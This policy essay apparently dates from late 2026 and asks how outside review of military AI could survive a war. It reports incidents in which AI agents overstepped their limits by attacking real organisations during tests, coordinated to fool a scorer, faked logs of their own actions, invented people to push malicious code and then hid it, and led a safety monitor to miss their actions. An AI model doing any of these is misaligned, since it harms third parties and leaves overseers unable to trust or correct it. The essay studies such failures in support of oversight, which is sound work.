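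Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), its own alert came on 19 July and the link was discovered the next day. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. In early July, they found that agents had taken control of the package store. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders handling the package store problem did not know about the message board.

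OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that this was far more than people had believed. Agents had also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, all in small trials.

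OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online, but the outsiders, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop a model that attacks the scorer.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not query the main model. But when they pointed out gaps in the first set of about 285 transcripts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set.

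### What publication set off

OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, prompted by that disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the three victims had noticed the break-ins before the review.

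Anthropic urged other developers to make the same check. Meta disclosed a case of its own within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The timing alone does not prove that OpenAI's announcement prompted the disclosure.

Anthropic found a fourth incident because it had agreed to an outside review. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a batch that their first search had missed. Anthropic (2026) reports that the batch included an attack from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

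Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. By September it thought that this reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers reran the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's own staff did this work, so it is stronger evidence for re-examining incidents than for having outsiders do it.

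### The British institute's discovery

Government testers in Britain found a different problem before the developers did. On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

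The institute's set-up helped to reveal this behaviour, because its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The discovery also involved some luck, because nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI admits that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner.

The institute published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic has since added imitations of the British incident and its own to its pre-release tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In October the company published a study of the British incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a further report from the institute.

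All of this came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's audit before the release had not revealed signs of misalignment this severe. METR had also made a quick check of the model, but it used 38 difficult software tasks to measure the model's capabilities, not what it might do without permission (METR, 2026).

### Reviews of a developer's argument

Outside evaluators also examine the reasoning behind a developer's claim that its models are safe. A low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument for it, as with the calculation about igniting the atmosphere. METR (2025) found the evidence in an Anthropic report on sabotage clear and reasonably complete. But in May 2026 it concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research (METR, 2026).

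In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a disagreement about judgement, and METR could be wrong. But a developer has little reason to argue against its own conclusion, so the disagreement might never have come up without outside review.

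In peacetime, too, outside reviewers can have access to evidence that they can't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors.

### How much would slip through?

Suppose that a developer's own tests catch 70% of serious problems and outsiders catch half of the rest. These numbers, and all the others in this calculation, are illustrative. The share that slips through is

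0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15,

or 15%. Without outsiders it is 30%, twice as much.

The benefit depends on outsiders finding problems that the developer missed. An evaluator who catches 70% of all problems adds nothing if they are the same 70%. Let r be the share of the developer's misses that outsiders cannot see either, because they use the same methods. If outsiders catch half of the others, the share that slips through is

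0.30 × [1 − 0.5 × (1 − r)].

| Share of the developer's misses that outsiders cannot see (r) | Slips through with outsiders | Slips through without outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Half | 22.5% | 30% |
| Four-fifths | 27% | 30% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

No one has measured r for frontier models, and the cases from 2026 are mixed evidence. The British testers worked differently from Anthropic's auditors and saw something new. But Irregular, the outside partner that built Anthropic's faulty tests, had not noticed the open connection either. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model missed some of the faked records.

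Khlaaf and Myers West would probably expect a high r. They argue that AI safety organizations and developers both use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in ways that have lost their engineering meaning. If they are right, the safety organizations were contributing less as evaluators than the simple calculation suggests, so removing them would do less harm.

A reviewer who sees different evidence can still make misaligned AI much easier to catch. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the repository incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When staff showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half.

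The calculation also holds the developer's catch rate fixed at 70%, but that rate may depend on whether the developer expects outside review. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident while preparing for METR's review. If a developer that expected no outside review caught only 60% of problems, 40% would slip through.

### What a war would add

These problems took weeks or months to find, and a war would shorten the time available. OpenAI first saw the message board about eight weeks before it found the link with Hugging Face. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the British discovery came seven weeks after Mythos 5's release. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models would leave less time than any of these took.

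Evaluators also treat time in use as evidence of safety. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe very low, partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had attacked outside systems in January, but nobody knew this at the time of the review. METR's statement was still accurate because it concerned public use, but a few weeks without a known major incident were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

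An army at war would also give models more authority. Anthropic thinks such behaviour by Claude is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling it to carry out a cyberattack and filters would add protection. A military cyber unit would order one, probably with the filters off. It might also give the model real passwords and let it act with fewer human approvals, whereas in the British case the code failed because one person refused it.

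Staff would find it harder to report a problem. The team that saw the message board in May was working in peacetime, yet its observation did not reach the leaders who needed it. In a secret programme, the law might limit whom such a team could tell, and anyone who asked to pause a model might seem to be helping the enemy. Outside investigators already feel some of this pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator who needed government clearance to keep working would have more to lose.

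### Objections to the value of outside review

Insiders find most problems because they hold the records, but outsiders prompt some of those discoveries. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) lists several problems that Anthropic disclosed in August, including agents that had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A competitor's announcement prompted Anthropic's main search, and METR's review led to the fourth incident. Counting problems by who found them therefore understates what outsiders contribute, and it leaves out the problems that nobody found.

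Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment. If a model behaves well only under test, outside testers and the developer will both miss the problem, which raises r. The 2026 simulations showed the opposite pattern. Models took severely harmful actions only when they had reasoned that something about the situation was fake, so those tests may have exaggerated the danger. Either pattern makes tests less valuable, whoever runs them. The problem applies less to investigations of what models did on real systems, such as the one at OpenAI.

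A third objection is that cleared government testers might get deeper access than outsiders have now. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they assessed the company's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Cleared testers might see training records and the models. In the simple calculation, if they caught 70% of the problems the developer missed, 9% of all problems would go undetected, fewer than with today's outsiders.

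This objection may well be right for a single model. But the known part of the American government's classified testing measures hacking ability, not whether a model would misuse it. Testers who published nothing also would not have prompted a search like Anthropic's in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, similarly said after the attack that no single company could solve AI safety "working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A government could warn other cleared developers at home, but it would be much less likely to warn an enemy's developers, even about a fault that could harm both sides.

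### Which harms could wait until after the war?

In all these incidents the damage was limited and people could still stop the models. The British institute stopped its tests within about an hour of the alert, and the public repository's own security systems removed the malicious package after roughly an hour. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face and rebuilt the affected systems. Many wartime failures would also be correctable, since an army could withdraw a faulty targeting model and an inquiry could establish what went wrong. Weaker review would make such failures more common, and they are serious even when they can be corrected.

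The argument for catastrophe depends on a harm that removes the ability to make corrections. Examples would be an AI system that escaped everyone's control, or a misaligned model that helped build its successors and passed its faults on to them. The second possibility is one reason METR's disagreement about automated research matters. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that developers can miss misaligned behaviour, but weak evidence for either outcome. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, and OpenAI's agents, although they coordinated, were trying to pass a test.

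The faked transcripts come closest to the catastrophic case because investigators can correct a fault after a war only if it still appears in the records. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale falsification but could not rule out that some agents had successfully altered their logs.

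## What could keep review going during a war?

Congress is unlikely to write a careful law on AI testing in the first weeks of a war, so most proposals for protecting review depend on steps taken beforehand. The six main proposals are to require a signed waiver before anyone skips a test, give security clearances to outside evaluators in advance, set up an opposing team inside a secret project, delay publication instead of cancelling it, separate testers from promoters, and agree on some rules with rivals. Most have precedents, which often show how the proposal could fail.

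### Waivers that an official must sign

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a testing requirement that is in a statute. Congress can allow exceptions to such a requirement and specify who may grant them, how long they last, and who must be told. The best precedent is a 1998 law that lets only the president waive the requirement that troops consent to taking unapproved drugs. No president is known to have used this power.

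The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced in March, would apply the same idea to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could not use them for lethal force without appropriate human judgement and supervision. The defense secretary could waive this ban for a particular system for up to a year at a time, but could not delegate the decision. The secretary would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more likely than a trained human operator to do something its commander did not intend. Congress would receive unclassified notice within five days, with a classified annex if necessary.

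The notice would have to include results from realistic tests, so the secretary could waive human supervision but not testing. The comparison with human operators is also demanding. If operators make such an error once in 1,000 decisions, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error, under the same 3/n rule that applied to the Nimrod's refuellings.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced in June, is broader. It covers AI that recommends targets, so it would apply to a system like Maven. An under secretary or a more senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had completed realistic testing and a legal review, among other steps. Congress would get notice 15 days before deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards. The bill would ban most autonomous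 weapons. To field one outside its exceptions, the defense secretary would need a joint resolution of Congress, and the permission would last three years, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026).

Both bills have loopholes. Gillibrand's requires the tests only "as appropriate to the application", and Slotkin's could let a secretary keep renewing a one-year waiver, since any serious war involves extraordinary circumstances. Notice to Congress matters only if its members act on it, though they do have some means of pressure. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate version of the annual defense bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. But a statute can't supply competent testers, as the cuts to the Pentagon's test office showed.

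In October Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed using the Pentagon's purchasing power instead. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes their bill, which would cover companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of recognizing their importance. They would also have to disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted on their own, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

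This bill would have been useful in 2026, when several developers learned months late what their models had done. But it relies on the companies to notice problems and report them to the Pentagon, which is their customer, so it would not create independent evaluation.

None of the three bills is known to have passed either chamber by early December. *S. 4656 (119th) Bill Overview*, from the legislation-tracking website PolicySoup, lists Gillibrand's June bill as still in committee. The easiest route into law is the annual defense bill, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use it to limit military AI. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* says Banks had worked on the reporting requirement in that bill. In June an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed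 voluntary guidance for AI contractors on spying and insider threats. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defense bill by mid-October.

Congress has already enacted a narrower waiver for AI. The 2026 defense law bars the Pentagon from using systems from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and certain other foreign suppliers, but the defense secretary can make case-by-case exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law shows that Congress is willing to limit which AI the military may use, though this law targets foreign suppliers rather than faulty models.

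### Evaluators with security clearances

Outside evaluation can continue under secrecy if the evaluators already hold clearances. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, includes a plan for this under the executive order of June 2026. The NSA director would keep the same powers over the classified benchmark, but someone else would run the tests.

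The testers would come from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already have secure buildings and cleared staff. A developer would volunteer a model, the Pentagon would assign it to a centre, and the centre would report whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or could not be classified. FAS suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The proposal's precedent is the government's process for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

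These centres would be independent of the developers, who could not fund them, but much less independent of the Pentagon, which would pay them, choose among them and receive their reports. In a war, the Pentagon would also be the customer most eager for the model. It would be better if another body chose the evaluators. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a suitable precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons plants. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president nominate its members.

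Evaluators also need a way to disagree with the agency that employs them. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews technical objections from staff, ideally with members from outside the objector's chain of command, and the objector can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt this process for a secret AI project and let a surrogate argue the case so that the objector could stay anonymous. But it is untested whether American whistleblower law protects people who use such channels. An agency could also punish an evaluator by withdrawing their security clearance, so the appeal would have to go to someone outside the programme.

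There was no public sign by early December that the administration had adopted the FAS plan. Senators of both parties have pressed for something similar. In October, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape a sandbox (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Their letter is not binding, but escape tests would examine what models do without permission, which the known part of the classified benchmark does not.

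### A team that must argue against the project

Besides checking calculations, the red team that Ord wanted for the Manhattan Project could have argued that the atmosphere might ignite, that the argument against ignition might be mistaken, or that even a very small remaining chance of ignition was too great a risk.

Ord also proposed having a separate team redo the analysis, and the project's own mistakes suggest that this team should have a different background from the first. For two years American scientists planned a uranium bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have fizzled. In 1941 British scientists told them about the problem and its solution. The British had been working on the same question separately, so they had not absorbed the same assumption. A government that gives security clearances only to its own citizens would lose this advantage, which is an argument for clearing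 some allied evaluators before a war.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AI project face built-in challenges at fixed points. The technical staff would have to present a safety case to the project's board of experts before training a large model, moving to the later stages of training, using the model internally or giving it new permissions. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. At each point, one team would estimate the risk and another would look for gaps in the safety work.

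Any member of staff could stop a training run immediately, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt the line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do. The person on duty to carry out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

The nuclear weapons safety board is a partial precedent. It has up to five members, no more than three from the same party. The Department of Energy must give the board access to its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. The proposed AI board could refuse permission. That would give it much more power, but it would also give a wartime president who disliked its decisions more reason to try to replace its members or ask Congress to overrule it.

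Red teams have a different weakness. Their objections may carry less weight than the same objections from a colleague, because everyone knows they are paid to object. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. A project that exists because of a war would find it very hard to pause.

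### Sealed reports with release dates

Evaluators who cannot publish during a war could still write a full report, seal it and set a date for its release. They could deposit copies with Congress and an archive outside the programme. They could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash would reveal practically nothing about the contents, but readers could later use it to check whether the released report had been altered.

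The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 accepted a simple form of delayed disclosure, since their papers could later appear with the original dates. In a more recent example that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, the defense secretary must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, and the reports must become public within 60 days, without any material that would threaten national security.

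A release date does little if officials can easily postpone it. The government has renewed some invention secrecy orders for decades, and LA-602 stayed classified until long after the war. Congress could make release automatic unless a named official signed a new explanation for each extension. This would leave a record of who wanted the delay, though it would not stop every abuse.

Delayed publication mainly helps people assign responsibility and learn for the next war. It does much less to make models already in use safer. If OpenAI had sealed its announcement about the Hugging Face attack until a war ended, Anthropic might have missed its own models' break-ins for years. Evaluators could reduce this problem by sealing the details but immediately releasing a general warning, such as advice to check that test machines are really offline. An enemy would read the warning too, but would learn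 little from it about any particular system.

### A tester with its own budget

After Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, civilian nuclear power had a regulator that did not also have to promote it. Rasser wants Congress to create a statutory AI security review agency, with CAISI as its technical core. It would review frontier models for 30 days before release, largely alongside developers' own tests. If someone reported a credible and acute threat, the agency could carry out a 72-hour review, impose temporary restrictions and then justify them in writing within 30 days. In June 2026 the government used an export order that took two models offline worldwide. In a case like that, the agency could require a patch or limit access instead.

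Three days is very little time to examine a frontier model. Rasser answers that the staff would be checking one claim against results from the earlier review. This is a good reason to test models thoroughly in peacetime, since those results make a short wartime test more informative.

To protect the agency from industry and politicians, its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms and its money would come from Congress, not from company fees. Several accredited evaluators would compete for its work, and GAO would review its performance. Rasser cites a proposal to give CAISI $100 million a year, more than three times its total funding since 2024.

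The plan is a response to the June shutdown and would work less well in a war. Review takes place before a model's release, so it might never cover a model that the military built in secret and did not release. Restrictions would also lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. This rule protects companies from arbitrary orders, but a wartime government could trigger it by moving the agency's staff elsewhere. The Pentagon's test office could report directly to Congress and still lost most of its civilian staff, so the law would need to protect a minimum number of posts as well as the agency's existence.

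Congress had not created the agency by early December, but it was considering related bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which deals with suspending dangerous models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a separate proposal from November, which followed a series of technology outages.

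### What enemies could still tell each other

Rival governments could agree in peacetime to notify each other of serious AI incidents. They would first need to agree on which incidents are serious, and their domestic rules already overlap. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. China's national emergency plan lists AI alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The European code of practice sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules do not require governments to warn a foreign rival, but they give negotiators some common categories to start from.

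The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement in 1971, promising to notify each other of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The agreement was never tested by open war between them, but some exchanges between enemies have continued in wartime. During the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies kept sending each other lists of prisoners through the Red Cross in Geneva, largely because each held the other's soldiers. This exchange mostly failed on the Eastern Front.

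Countries at war would probably share notices of AI incidents only if doing so served both sides. No army would tell its enemy about a fault in its own targeting model, because the enemy could exploit the fault. It might warn the enemy, perhaps through a neutral country, about a system that had escaped control and was spreading, since that could harm both sides. Even then, the receiving government might suspect a trick.

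Limits on AI development would be harder to maintain, because each side would suspect the other of breaking them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national laboratory develop ways to check compliance, such as measuring electricity use to detect secret training or building controls into chips. Its staff could work outside the secret project with lower clearances, which would let them cooperate with foreign researchers. Inspectors would have to leave when fighting began. Satellites could still help find undeclared data centres without the other side's cooperation, but they could not show whether anyone had tested the models inside.

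### When is a two-week test worth the delay?

Most of these proposals could slow deployment. In a war, delay can lead to deaths or even defeat, so the Allies were probably right to build the Liberty ships in a hurry. Wartime governments would be right to abandon a review system that ignored these dangers, and they would soon do so.

For an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a new planning model would save four lives a day. A two-week delay then costs 4 × 14 = 56 lives. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a serious fault, that the test would catch half of such faults, and that a missed one would cost 1,000 lives. On average, the test saves

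0.10 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 lives,

slightly fewer than the delay costs. The army should not run the full test.

But it could run a shorter test. A three-day test that caught 30% of serious faults would save 30 lives and lose 12 through delay. The table shows the lives saved by finding faults minus those lost through delay.

| Cost of a missed fault | Three-day test | Two-week test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives | 18 saved | 6 lost |
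| 5,000 lives | 138 saved | 194 saved |

In general, a test is worth running if

p × d × H > b × t,

where p is the chance of a serious fault, d is the share of such faults that the test catches, H is the harm from a missed one, b is the benefit the model would bring each day and t is the length of the delay in days. The people promoting a model will usually supply b, and they have a reason to exaggerate it. Testers may similarly exaggerate p.

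A small chance of a very large loss can outweigh the other figures in the calculation, whether it favors testing or skipping it. If a two-week delay raised the chance of defeat by one in a thousand, and defeat would cost a million lives, the delay would cost another 1,000 lives on average, more than the test saves in either row of the table. A supporter of testing could reply that there is a one in a thousand chance of a fault that would kill ten million people. If the test caught half of such faults, it would save 5,000 lives on average. Both estimates are guesses, but a written waiver would at least require the official who relied on one to explain its source.

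An army can also make delay less harmful by giving the model low-risk work while testing continues, much as the Pentagon kept testing MRAPs after the first ones reached Iraq. This works for faults whose harm grows with use, such as errors in planning supply convoys. It offers little protection against a model that might escape control, because a single copy with the wrong permissions could be enough for that to happen.
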